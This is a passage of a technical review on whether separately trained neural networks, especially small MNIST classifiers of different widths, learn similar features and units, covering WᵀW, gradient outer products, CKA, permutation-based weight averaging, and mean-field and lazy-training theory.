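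With one hidden unit, WᵀW contains a single direction, the unit's weight image. With h units, it contains at most h independent directions. WᵀW is 784 × 784 at every width, so we can compare networks of different widths directly.

Swapping units or flipping the sign of a unit's weights doesn't change WᵀW. Two one-unit networks with opposite weights therefore have the same WᵀW, although ReLU gives them different features. This can also happen in wider layers. With two pixels, units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same WᵀW as units with weights (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), but only the second pair includes a unit that switches off when the second pixel is brighter than the first. So networks can respond to the same directions without sharing a feature space. Scaling a unit does change WᵀW, so a comparison should first put all units on a common scale.

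### What untrained networks already share

One way to compare the matrices A and B of two networks is to multiply their matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of both matrices:

overlap = Σ AₚqBₚq / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

With one unit per network, this measure is the squared cosine of the angle between the two weight images. For two networks with random weights, the measure is about h / (h + 785), which grows quickly with width.

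| Hidden units in each network | Overlap between two untrained networks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 |

Very wide random layers respond about equally to every direction, so any two of them overlap strongly by chance. Using more test images can't reduce this overlap, because it is computed from the weights alone. We can remove most of it by subtracting each network's starting weights before computing WᵀW, which leaves only what training changed.

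### The link to the average gradient

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes WᵀW proportional to the average gradient outer product, G. For a network with one output, G is the average of ggᵀ over all the training images, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels of one image. With ten outputs, we add up the matrices for the ten. If the proposal is right, a layer comes to respond most strongly to the changes in its input that most affect the network's output.

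For a classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU units, we can write G out in full:

G = WᵀMW, where Mᵢⱼ = (aᵢ · aⱼ) × (share of images that activate both unit i and unit j)

and aᵢ lists the ten outgoing weights of unit i. With one unit, M is a single number, so G is always proportional to WᵀW and the proposal is true by arithmetic. With more units it can fail. A unit with large incoming weights and no outgoing weights, for example, adds a lot to WᵀW and nothing to G.

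Like an attribution map, G depends only on the function that a network computes, which makes it the better matrix for comparing separate runs.

The exact form of the link depends on the network. Suppose we remove ReLU and call the table of outgoing weights A. Then M is AᵀA. If training also keeps the two layers balanced, so that AᵀA = WWᵀ, we get

G = WᵀWWᵀW = (WᵀW)²

and WᵀW is the square root of G rather than a multiple of it. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for linear networks with L layers of weights, WᵀW is proportional to G raised to the power 1/L. They also found nonlinear networks that fit their training data as closely as one likes and still break the link. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the square root for networks with one hidden layer, and notes that the match is typically close but imperfect.

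### How well the link holds

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested their proposal on five yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, such as whether the person is smiling, and on photographs of house numbers. The networks had five hidden layers of 64 units. In the first layer, the correlation between the entries of WᵀW and G was 0.95 for house numbers and between 0.97 and 0.998 for faces. The first-layer weights started extremely close to zero, a condition that favours the proposal. On 121 tabular data sets, with 1,024 units per layer, the median correlation was above 0.85.

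The link weakened as Radhakrishnan and colleagues widened the layers from 64 to 1,024 units, and also when they made the starting weights larger. They connect the effect of width to lazy training, in which very wide networks barely change their hidden units. So a wider first layer may reflect the task less closely, even if it is more similar to the first layers of other runs.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a different formula for WᵀW. It applies when the training recipe also shrinks all weights and training has run until nothing changes. At that point, the pull of the loss on each unit's weights exactly balances the shrinking:

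λwⱼ = −(1/n) × Σ (rate at which the loss on image i changes with unit j's sum) × xᵢ

Here λ sets the strength of the shrinking, n is the number of training images and xᵢ is image i. Every weight image is therefore a weighted sum of training images. In five runs on MNIST with networks of five hidden layers, the resulting formula for WᵀW generally fitted better at the end of training than the gradient link did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases where the gradient link fails almost completely.

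Under the balance equation, all runs draw on the same components, but they can combine them differently. Every point where training can stop satisfies the equation, including the poor local minima where a narrow network may get stuck.

These correlations each compare two matrices from the same network, so they can't show whether separate runs agree. Radhakrishnan and colleagues came closer to testing this with a learning method that has no hidden units and no random starting weights. It predicts from the similarity between a new image and the training images, computes G, uses G to reweight the pixels, and repeats. On 12 yes-or-no questions about faces, they compared the strongest direction it found with the one in the first layer of a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The correlation was above 0.99 for all 12. These directions have 27,648 entries, so chance can't explain the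 match. On such tasks, the data seem to determine the strongest direction almost completely. Telling ten digits apart takes several directions, and the weaker ones may well be less reproducible.

### Separate runs of wider convolutional networks

The best-known results on width compare hidden values rather than weights. Morcos and colleagues compared networks within groups of five equally wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that networks in the wider groups were more alike. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since they compared 128 filters at every width. If they used all 50,000 training images, the chance level for squared correlations was only about 0.003.

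Accuracy is harder to rule out as an explanation. The correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96, so networks that resembled each other more also tended to be more accurate. This experiment can't separate the agreement that comes with accuracy from a direct effect of width.

In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture. Five learned the true labels, and five memorised labels that had been shuffled once at random. In the later layers, the true-label networks were clearly more alike than the shuffled-label networks, which resembled one another no more than they resembled the true-label networks, even though they had all memorised the same labels. Layer size can't explain this difference because it was the same in both groups. In the early layers, the networks in one group were as alike as those in the other, which suggests that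 agreement there comes from the images rather than the labels.

Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks on the CIFAR-10 test images and found that CKA approached 1 as the layers widened. Early layers reached this level with fewer channels than later ones. Networks were usually more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network, so narrow networks may learn similar representations to each other that differ from those of wider networks. Trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other, but that comparison did not vary width, and the CKA scores by width are not corrected for chance.

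In the final hidden layer, which had 64 units, two trained networks shared about ten directions. There are also ten classes, so much of the agreement in that layer may amount to sorting images by label.

These findings are hard to apply to a tiny digit classifier because its only hidden layer works on raw pixels, like an early layer, and feeds the logits directly, like a late one.

### Agreement up to a rotation

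In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), Guth, Ménard and colleagues tested whether hidden layers converge to a common form as networks widen. They varied width over a 64-fold range in scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. Scattering networks have fixed spatial filters and learn only how to combine the filters' outputs. For each layer, the researchers found the rotation that best matched its hidden values to those of a wide reference network, then measured the remaining mismatch on test images.

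The error fell with width in every layer of the scattering networks and in most layers of the ResNet. In the last few ResNet layers, it was still about as large as the hidden values at the greatest width. Fitting the rotation on one set of images and testing it on another guards against overfitting, but it doesn't remove the similarity that networks have before training. Guth and colleagues' convergence theorem also covers networks with random weights, so a falling error alone doesn't show that runs learned the same features.

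Their results on weights address this problem better. In scattering networks with three hidden layers, they rotated the inputs to each layer into a common position, then computed WᵀW divided by the width. They averaged the result over ten networks at each width. As width grew, the average approached that of the widest networks.

Guth and colleagues could also distinguish the learned part of the matrix, a limited number of strong directions, from the long tail of weak directions left over from the random start. In a layer of 128 units, about 30 directions accounted for nearly all the classification accuracy. Networks trained from different starts shared these directions, so the random start can't explain the overlap.

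Guth and colleagues do not show results for the first layer, which converged differently, and a classifier with one hidden layer has no later ones to compare. A related finding gives some reason to expect separate runs to agree. In a deeper scattering network, the directions a layer's weights learned were close to those along which its inputs varied most, especially in the earlier layers. If the same is true of digits, hidden units in every run would respond mainly to the few directions in which handwritten digits vary most.

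### What a wide layer keeps on MNIST

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, used MNIST, though with convolutional networks. They compared a network with 20 units in the layer before the output to one with 2,048. Both reached 99.0 per cent accuracy, so accuracy can't explain the differences between them.

They placed the hidden values for each image on a two-dimensional map and generated pictures that would produce the typical values in each region. Both networks separated the ten digits. The wide network also grouped images of the same digit by style, with separate clusters for 4s closed at the top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. The narrow network showed none of these groups. Maps made the same way from raw pixels had less distinct clusters.

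The gap was clearer when Gilboa and Gur-Ari shifted the training digits sideways by up to 28 positions. The two networks reached 96.0 and 96.8 per cent accuracy, but only the wide one arranged the images of a digit in a ring, ordered by how far they had been shifted.

They then trained fully connected networks to report the shift instead of the digit. The networks ranged from 20 hidden layers of 250 units to one hidden layer of 2,000, with roughly equal numbers of parameters. All did about equally well. They froze the hidden layers and trained a new output layer to recognise the digits. Its accuracy rose steeply with width up to 784 units, the number of pixels, and more slowly after that. At 784 units it only matched a linear classifier on raw pixels, so much of the improvement up to that point probably came from losing less of the image. The narrowest networks were also the deepest, which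 makes the effect of width harder to isolate.

These experiments compare widths rather than seeds, but they bear on what separate wide runs could have in common. Two 20-unit networks that keep little information beyond which digit is shown can share little else, while two wide networks may both encode whether a 4 is closed. But a wide layer of random weights would preserve such details too, so networks that keep the same information have not necessarily learned the same features.

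### Can many narrow networks replace a wide one?

If each narrow run learns a few of the features that a wide network learns, pooling enough narrow runs should recover all of them. *How does overparameterization affect features?* tests this with two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a small transformer on pairs of sentences. The narrow networks were between a sixteenth and half of the full width, and the results are averages over four seeds.

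The experiment pooled enough narrow networks to match the wide network's parameter count. A network an eighth as wide has roughly 1/64 of the parameters, so this takes about 64 networks, which together have eight times as many features as the wide one. A regression then fitted each feature of the wide network as a weighted sum of the pooled features. The score was the average share of variance left unexplained.

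The standard of comparison was how well a second wide network predicted the first. Pools of half-width networks did nearly as well, but pools of networks at an eighth or a sixteenth of the width did much worse. Before training, pools of narrow networks captured the wide network's features well, so the gap came from training and not from the number of features.

In the other direction, a wide network also could not fully reproduce the features of much narrower ones. The parts the narrow networks missed were important to the wide network's accuracy, but adding the parts the wide network missed brought no improvement.

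This is evidence against the idea that narrow networks learn random subsets of a wide network's features. However, the narrow networks were still large compared with a tiny classifier. A standard ResNet-18 ends with 512 channels, so a version one-sixteenth as wide still ends with 32. A one-unit digit classifier might differ more from wide networks in what it learns, because its single feature has to help with all ten digits.

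### Nearly the same probabilities, different feature spaces

For very narrow digit classifiers, matching outputs can guarantee a matching feature space. Suppose two networks of the same width give every image the same ten probabilities. Then the differences between the logit for 0 and the nine other logits also match. Each difference is a weighted sum of the h hidden values plus a constant, which gives nine equations for each network. If h is nine or less and the outgoing weights are varied enough, we can solve these equations for the hidden values, so each network's hidden values are weighted sums of the other's plus constants. With ten or more units, nine equations are too few, so wider networks can give identical probabilities without sharing a feature space.

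This guarantee is fragile, because two networks can give almost the same probabilities while their hidden values have no close linear relation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* by constructing an example. Each class forms a cluster in a two-dimensional space, and the second network arranges the same clusters in a different order. For each image, both networks give nearly all the probability to the same class. The tiny probabilities of the other classes depend on which clusters are neighbours, so they differ between the networks, but they hardly affect the comparison of outputs.

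Increasing the size of the output weights from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the average canonical correlation between the hidden values never rose above 0.001.

A milder version occurs in real training. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with only two values in the last hidden layer. Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. One run placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses, so their arrangements differed only in part. Two-unit digit classifiers could likewise arrange the ten digits in different orders.

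Nielsen and colleagues also tested width, in a task where networks sorted points on a plane by their angle. Each network had three layers of 16 to 256 units, followed by a layer of two values, and they trained 20 networks from different seeds at each width. As the networks widened, these two values became more similar across runs, and the similarity varied less between pairs of runs. The compared layer always had two values, so the similarity expected by chance did not grow with width, which makes this result one of the clearest pieces of evidence that width itself matters. But they kept only the runs with more than 90 per cent accuracy, which in the six-class version left 16 of 20 at the smallest width and all 20 at the largest. Excluding the less accurate runs probably made the narrow networks look more alike than they were.

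In this task, the layers before the two values varied in width. In a tiny digit classifier, the layer we compare itself varies in width, so the experiment is better evidence for the general claim than for what happens between one hidden unit and ten.

### Pixel maps from separate runs

The diagonal of WᵀW gives a simple map of the pixels that a network uses, which can be unexpected. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick and found that its map highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points when they replaced the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips, but by 27.22 points when they did the same with the eyes.

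Each of these maps describes one network. Morcos, Kornblith, Guth, Nielsen and their colleagues compare separate runs using hidden values or weights, so they don't directly test whether attribution maps become more alike as width increases. Testing this on MNIST would also require the baselines described earlier, such as pairs of untrained networks.

Two networks can have identical pixel maps and still use different features. For example, a unit with weights (1, 1) and a unit with weights (1, −1) both give the two pixels equal importance, but the first measures the total ink and the second measures the difference between the pixels. The overlap between their WᵀW matrices is zero.

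## Do wider networks also share the same individual units?

Wider networks probably don't share the same individual units, at the widths tested so far. In networks trained on photographs, the units of separate runs match about equally well whether the layers are narrow or wide. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks works better as the networks get wider. Experiments have since found that averaging can succeed without matching units, though the improvement at first looked like a sign of them.

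### One feature space, different units

The earlier network has one unit for top ink, u, and one for bottom ink, v. A second network could have units for u + v and u − v. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a bias of 392 on the u − v unit keeps its input from going negative on any image, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. Half the sum of the second network's units gives u and half their difference gives v, apart from constants that the output biases can absorb. The two networks therefore share a feature space, and both CCA and linear CKA give them a score of 1. But if u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every unit in one network has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every unit in the other, so no unit has an exact match.

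In wider layers, individual units can match far less closely. If each of one network's h units mixes all of the other's evenly, CKA is still 1, but every correlation between a unit in one network and a unit in the other has size 1/√h, which is 0.5 for four units and 0.125 for 64.

ReLU limits this kind of mixing, because a single unit usually can't compute a mixture of several units' outputs from the pixels. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how much this matters in a convolutional network with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They randomly rotated a layer's sums before ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the later ones, then repeated this for the next layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights. So a network can't use just any mixture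 of its features as units, though several different sets of units might work equally well.

### How many units have partners?

Li and colleagues compared four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet from different starting weights, with accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of one another. They paired each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose values correlated most strongly with its own. They also tried one-to-one pairing, which gave the same partners for most of the well-matched units.

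| Convolutional layer | Units with a partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| First | 83% |
| Second | 63% |
| Third | 37% |
| Fourth | 8% |
| Fifth | 25% |

The threshold is lenient, because at a correlation of 0.5 one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. The sum-and-difference networks would easily meet it. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks and others in only one.

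Li and colleagues then allowed one-to-many matches by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty for using many of them. In the first layer, the predictions used an average of 4.7 of the other network's 96 units and had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, they used an average of 2.5 units and had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without the penalty, possibly because the fitting had failed.

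Li and colleagues looked for many-to-many matches by clustering the units of both networks together. One cluster contained four units from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects. They concluded that separate networks share small subspaces but often divide them among units differently.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact definition of matching groups. Two groups match within ε if every unit in each group can be reproduced by a weighted sum of the units in the other, with an error of at most ε times the size of that unit's values. A match is "simple" if it can't be built by combining smaller matches. Many one-to-one simple matches would mean that the networks share individual units, while large simple matches would mean that they share only feature spaces. After centring, the sum-and-difference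 networks form a simple match of two units with two.

To find the largest match, Wang and colleagues start with both whole layers and remove any unit that the units left in the other layer can't reproduce. Each removal can make more units impossible to reproduce. They found very little matching in almost all convolutional layers, which they say contradicts the prevailing expectation.

This result conflicts less with high CKA scores than it may seem. Even at ε = 0.5, the other group has to account for 75 per cent of each unit's squared values. Weak units also count as much as strong ones, whereas CKA depends mostly on the strong directions.

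### Averaging two networks

Another way to test for matching units is to average the weights of two networks. The barrier is the rise in loss along the straight line between them, and researchers often measure it only at the halfway point:

barrier = loss of the averaged network − average of the two losses

Unless the units are reordered first, this test can fail even for two copies of the same network. If the units are ordered u, v in one copy and v, u in the other, averaging gives two identical units that each measure half of the total ink, so the averaged network can no longer compare the top of the image with the bottom.

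Reordering the units is an assignment problem. Let cᵢⱼ be the similarity between unit i in one network and unit j in the other, such as the correlation between their values. The best ordering π gives each unit i its own partner π(i) and maximises

c₁,π(1) + c₂,π(2) + … + cₕ,π(h)

Matching the most similar pair of units first can miss the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose unit 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the other network's two units, and unit 2 has similarities of 0.7 and 0.1. Choosing the 0.9 first leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing gives 1.5. Two layers of 100 units can be paired in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, but standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying them all.

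*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) also matched units by their weights, without using any images. With one hidden layer, the similarity between units i and j is wᵢ · wⱼ + aᵢ · aⱼ, where w lists a unit's incoming weights and a its outgoing ones. In deeper networks, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best orders together is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient way to do it exactly. Instead, they improved the order of one layer at a time.

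### Where averaging works on MNIST

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that the right reordering of units removes the barrier between most pairs of sufficiently wide networks trained by gradient descent. Their MNIST classifiers had one hidden layer of 8 to 32,768 units. Before reordering, the barrier rose with width, peaked near the smallest size that could fit the training data, and then fell. With 1,024 units it was 0.017, compared with 0.885 for an 18-layer convolutional network on the same digits. They report that a trial-and-error search for better orderings reduced the barrier to zero at every width.

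In an experiment on smaller networks, Entezari and colleagues trained 100 MNIST networks at each of several widths, starting from four units, and looked for the best ordering of units for each pair. Barriers reached about 80 before reordering, apparently in percentage points of error, and still reached about 30 afterwards among networks of four and eight units. That is hard to reconcile with a zero barrier at eight units, unless all the large values came from the four-unit networks.

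Four units have only 24 orderings and eight have 40,320, so a program can try every one. If a barrier remains under every ordering, the networks differ in more than the order of their units. This is some of the most direct evidence that tiny digit classifiers learn different units in different runs. But the barrier was much lower, at most about 10, on a route through a third network, which counts against the runs falling into a few sharply separate groups.

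Entezari and colleagues also proved that a good reordering exists for wide, untrained networks with one hidden layer. Their bound on the error shrinks as

h^(−1/(2d + 4))

where d is the number of inputs. For MNIST, d is 784 and the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the bound would require 2¹⁵⁷² times as many units. The error itself may fall much faster, but the theorem gives no reason to expect matching units at realistic widths.

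Ainsworth and colleagues reached a zero barrier on MNIST with three hidden layers of 512 units, and the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original. They tested only this size on MNIST. When they varied width on CIFAR-10, averaging failed at the standard width but worked in much wider networks. They report that it also fails, among other cases, for networks that are too narrow, networks early in training, and MNIST classifiers trained with unsuitable step sizes. They suggest that narrow networks may be related by more general linear maps, as the sum-and-difference networks are, instead of by reorderings.

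In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) varied the width of fully connected networks. On Fashion-MNIST, reordering units removed the barrier in wide networks but only reduced it in narrower ones, and the results on MNIST were similar. They also applied the orderings found after training to the networks' random initial weights. The average of two untrained networks then classified images well above chance, so part of the match exists before training.

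Theory also suggests that the barrier doesn't fall steadily with width. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied students with one hidden layer that learn to copy a teacher network. Even after reordering, the barrier fell, rose to a peak and fell again as the student widened, a pattern called double descent. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a more recent theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but it covers low-loss connections in general and doesn't establish that units match or that straight-line averaging works.

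### Does easier averaging mean that units match?

Brown and colleagues considered two explanations for why averaging gets easier with width. The units of separate runs might become more alike, or averaging might harm wide networks less even if their units are no more alike. To distinguish between these, they measured the correlation between paired units after the best reordering. As the width of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 increased to 32 times the standard, the barrier fell but the correlation stayed nearly constant.

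Brown and colleagues found that the barrier also fell with width when they didn't reorder the units. They then tried averaging a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. The loss of accuracy also shrank with width, although a random network has no learned units to match. They conclude that averaging overstates how similar the units are, largely because wide networks are more robust to noise in their weights.

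Even the sum-and-difference networks average fairly well. Ignoring biases, if both networks output u and we average all their weights after pairing u with u − v and v with u + v, the averaged network outputs 0.875u − 0.125v. This is close to u, even though no two units had a correlation above 0.71.

The comparison with untrained networks is even stronger evidence against shared units. At all but the narrowest widths, units matched better between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. Training therefore seems to make units less alike across networks, at least by this measure. However, the measure averages over all units and layers, so it could miss a small set of important units that match well.

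Brown's group also found that units match much better when two networks share the same frozen early layers, which give the later layers identical inputs. In digit classifiers with one hidden layer, that layer always receives identical inputs because it takes the pixels directly, and Li and colleagues found the most matches in the layer that takes pixels as input. So units in these classifiers may match better than Brown's averages suggest. These experiments don't show whether matching improves as the layer widens.

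Lining up pairs of networks also doesn't show that all runs share one set of units. If they did, a single ordering of each network's units would line it up with every other network at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that earlier work had found orderings only for one pair at a time. It reports that barriers among three networks fall with width, the first evidence that a common ordering may be possible.

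### Averaging without reordering

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that sufficiently wide networks average well with their units in the original order, or even in a random one. On MNIST, averaging fully connected networks at 16 times their base width lowered accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points without reordering the units, and by no measurable amount with reordering. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by 2.5 points without reordering and 4.9 with it, though the second figure varied widely between trials.

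Their explanation is almost the opposite of matching. Suppose two networks each have four hidden units. Network A uses only units 1 and 2, network B uses only units 3 and 4, and all weights on the unused units are zero. Averaging halves the incoming and outgoing weights of every unit, so each unit contributes a quarter of what it did before. Apart from the output biases, the logits are

¼ × (logits of A) + ¼ × (logits of B)

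The averaged network gives the same answers as adding A's and B's logits, but with less confidence. Ito and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the logits before measuring the loss. Averaging works here because the networks use different positions in the layer, so it would work even if A's units did not resemble B's.

Real networks only approximate this. In the wide networks that Ito and colleagues tested, most units in the second hidden layer barely responded to any image, and the strongly active units of two networks overlapped less as width grew. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, encourages this pattern. When Ito and colleagues used much less weight decay, averaging failed, most clearly in convolutional networks. But Entezari and colleagues used no weight decay and still found small barriers between wide MNIST classifiers before reordering, so weight decay can't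 be the whole explanation.

This way of averaging needs spare units, which a classifier with four or eight hidden units is unlikely to have. A low barrier after reordering is therefore better evidence of matching units in a tiny network than in a wide one. For wide digit classifiers, correlations between paired units would be more informative, but none of these studies reports them for MNIST across widths.

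## Why would extra width make separate runs alike?

Separate runs could become more alike as width increases for three reasons. A network with more hidden units may learn more of the useful features, so each run misses fewer (coverage). The output may be an average over many units, in which the differences between runs largely cancel (averaging). Or the hidden units' weights may hardly change during training, so every run relies on a large random sample of the same kinds of starting features (lazy training). Coverage is probably the most important between one and ten units, where there is little to average over. In wide networks, any of the three can produce the same agreement in outputs.

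### More units find more features

Suppose there are ten useful features, and each hidden unit ends up with one of them at random, independently of the other units. One unit misses a given feature with probability 0.9, so all h units miss it with probability 0.9ʰ. The expected number of features that a run finds is therefore

10 × (1 − 0.9ʰ)

Let q = 1 − 0.9ʰ be the chance that a run finds a given feature. Two runs both find it with probability q², and at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)², or q(2 − q). Dividing the expected number of shared features by the expected number found by either run gives

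q² / (q(2 − q)) = q / (2 − q)

| Hidden units | Features found by one run | Shared features as a fraction of those found by either run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

With one unit, one pair of runs in ten shares its only feature and the other nine share nothing.

Some features are more likely to be learned than others. Common features make narrow runs more alike than the table suggests, while rare ones keep runs different even at larger widths. For example, if each unit has a 1 per cent chance of learning a feature, only about 40 per cent of runs with 50 units will learn it.

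Real units also don't learn independently, except perhaps during the early alignment phase, when all the weights are tiny. Once one unit has learned a feature, it shrinks the errors that would have pulled other units towards that feature. If this prevented all duplication, ten units would be enough to find all ten features. The CIFAR-10 pooling experiment described earlier is also evidence against independence, because pools of very narrow networks lacked features that a wide network had. If units learned independently, ten networks of five units would together find as many features as one network of 50.

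A unit can also carry a blend of features. If every unit carried a random blend of all ten, any ten units would span the whole feature space, ignoring ReLU. Two ten-unit runs would then span the same space, even if no unit in one resembled a unit in the other.

This version fits the evidence on individual units better. In the original calculation, a unit's chance of having a partner in another run is 1 − 0.9ʰ, which rises from 10 per cent with one unit to 99.5 per cent with 50. But Brown and colleagues found that the correlation between paired units hardly changed as they widened a convolutional network. If coverage explains the growing agreement, wider networks probably cover more of the feature space, rather than more of a list of features with one unit each.

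### A wide layer as a parallel search

There is good evidence from an artificial task that width helps a network find features. In *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on the settings of 100 switches. The label depended on whether an even or odd number of three particular switches were on, and the network had to learn which three. The settings of any one or two switches gave no information about the label. With the same number of examples, wider networks generally succeeded in a larger share of 50 runs.

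Edelman and colleagues describe width as a parallel search. Every unit starts from different random weights, and a few lucky ones can identify the right switches from far fewer examples than the rest. Their theorem covers units that start with only a few non-zero weights, which makes the luck easy to calculate. If a unit starts out connected to ten of the 100 switches, the chance that these include all three relevant ones is about 1 in 1,350. The chance that at least one of h units has all three is

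1 − (1 − 1/1350)ʰ

This is 7 per cent for 100 units, 52 per cent for 1,000 and 98 per cent for 5,000. The formula is the one used for coverage, applied to a much rarer feature.

Successful runs on this task have to agree because only one set of switches is right. Digits have many useful features, and a single weighted sum of the pixels can compute quite a few of them. A unit therefore needs less luck to find one, and different sets of features may work equally well. Edelman and colleagues also found that wide networks with sparse starting weights did better on real tabular data, but they did not test whether separate runs found the same features.

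### Averaging over many units

Suppose a logit is the average of what the h units contribute:

f(x) = (g₁(x) + … + gₕ(x)) / h

Before training, the units' weights are independent draws from one distribution. On any given image, the contributions are therefore independent and have the same variance, v. The variance of their sum is h × v, and dividing the sum by h divides its variance by h²:

variance of f(x) = hv / h² = v/h

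One run typically differs from the average over all runs by √(v/h). If v is 1, this difference is 0.5 with four units and 0.1 with 100. *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula averaged over all the examples.

This result depends on dividing the sum by h. Ordinary initialization uses outgoing weights of about 1/√h, which amounts to dividing by √h instead. The variance is then hv/h = v at every width. The logits of untrained networks therefore don't become more alike as the networks widen, and any agreement between ordinary networks has to come from training.

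Training also makes the units depend on one another, since each unit's gradient depends on the errors of the whole network. Mean-field theory handles this by treating the units as a cloud of points in the space of possible weights. If the network is infinitely wide and its output is an average over its units, the starting distribution, the data and the training recipe fully determine how the cloud moves. Every run then learns the same function, even though its units may move a long way. The units of a finite network are a random sample that roughly follows the same path.

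*Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a central limit theorem for this sample in networks with one hidden layer. The deviations from the infinite network follow a bell curve and shrink as 1/√h when the number of training steps grows in proportion to the width.

Chen and colleagues proved that the deviations stay on the 1/√h scale throughout training. Under further conditions, they end up no larger than if we had drawn the units afresh from the cloud at the end of training. If the infinite network fits every training example and its loss falls fast enough, the deviations on those examples eventually shrink to zero relative to 1/√h. This last result is weaker than it sounds, because two networks that fit the same labels have to agree on the training examples anyway. The theorems require a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

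*Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks* (Pham, 2021) extended the theory to networks with several hidden layers. In very wide networks, training gradually moves towards solutions whose outputs vary least between runs, even after the loss has reached its minimum. The theory is better at predicting how fast the differences shrink than how large they are. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), the earlier theorems leave the exact distribution of the differences largely implicit, even for one hidden layer.

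Averaging could also explain why feature spaces seem to converge when individual units do not. A hidden layer's similarity between two images is a sum over units, so after division by the width h it converges as h grows, just as the output does, and CKA depends only on these similarities. But the units of two runs are like two random samples from one cloud of points, and these needn't contain matching points, especially when each point has hundreds of coordinates. Matches would be common only if the cloud had collapsed onto a few points, which Chen and colleagues expect when training also penalises large weights.

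### When the hidden units hardly move

Suppose training has to raise a logit by 1. If the logit is an average over h hidden units, each unit's contribution has to rise by 1, however wide the network is. If we divide the sum by √h instead, a rise of δ in every contribution raises the logit by √h × δ, so each contribution only has to rise by 1/√h. That is 0.5 with four units, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. A very wide network can therefore fit its training data while its hidden units barely change.

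Chizat, Oyallon and Bach called this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) and argued that it comes from the scaling rather than from width itself. If we multiply the sum of contributions by a factor s, each contribution has to change by about 1/(hs). As the network widens, training becomes lazy if hs grows without limit, which happens for s = 1/√h but not for s = 1/h.

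A lazy network behaves like a linear model because the effect of a small change in each weight on the output stays nearly constant during training. Learning then only requires finding the right combination of these nearly fixed responses. Averaging makes wide lazy runs agree too, but the average is over the responses of many random units that have learned almost nothing.

Lazy training can make networks much less accurate. When Chizat and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to copy a three-unit teacher, those with s = 1/√h did worse as they widened, while those with s = 1/h stayed close to zero error. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet reached 91.0 per cent accuracy with ordinary training and 56.7 per cent with lazy training. Lazy training also rules out the parallel search on the switch task. Edelman and colleagues note that the number of examples a network with fixed features needs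 grows as the cube of the number of switches, however wide the network is.

### How the recipe decides

With ordinary starting weights, one training step with learning rate η changes each outgoing weight by roughly η, but each unit's weighted sum by only about η/√h. The changes to the h outgoing weights add up, so they move the logits by about ηh. To keep this movement the same at every width, η has to shrink as 1/h. The weighted sums then move by about h^(−3/2) per step, an eighth as far with four units as with one, and a thousandth as far with 100.

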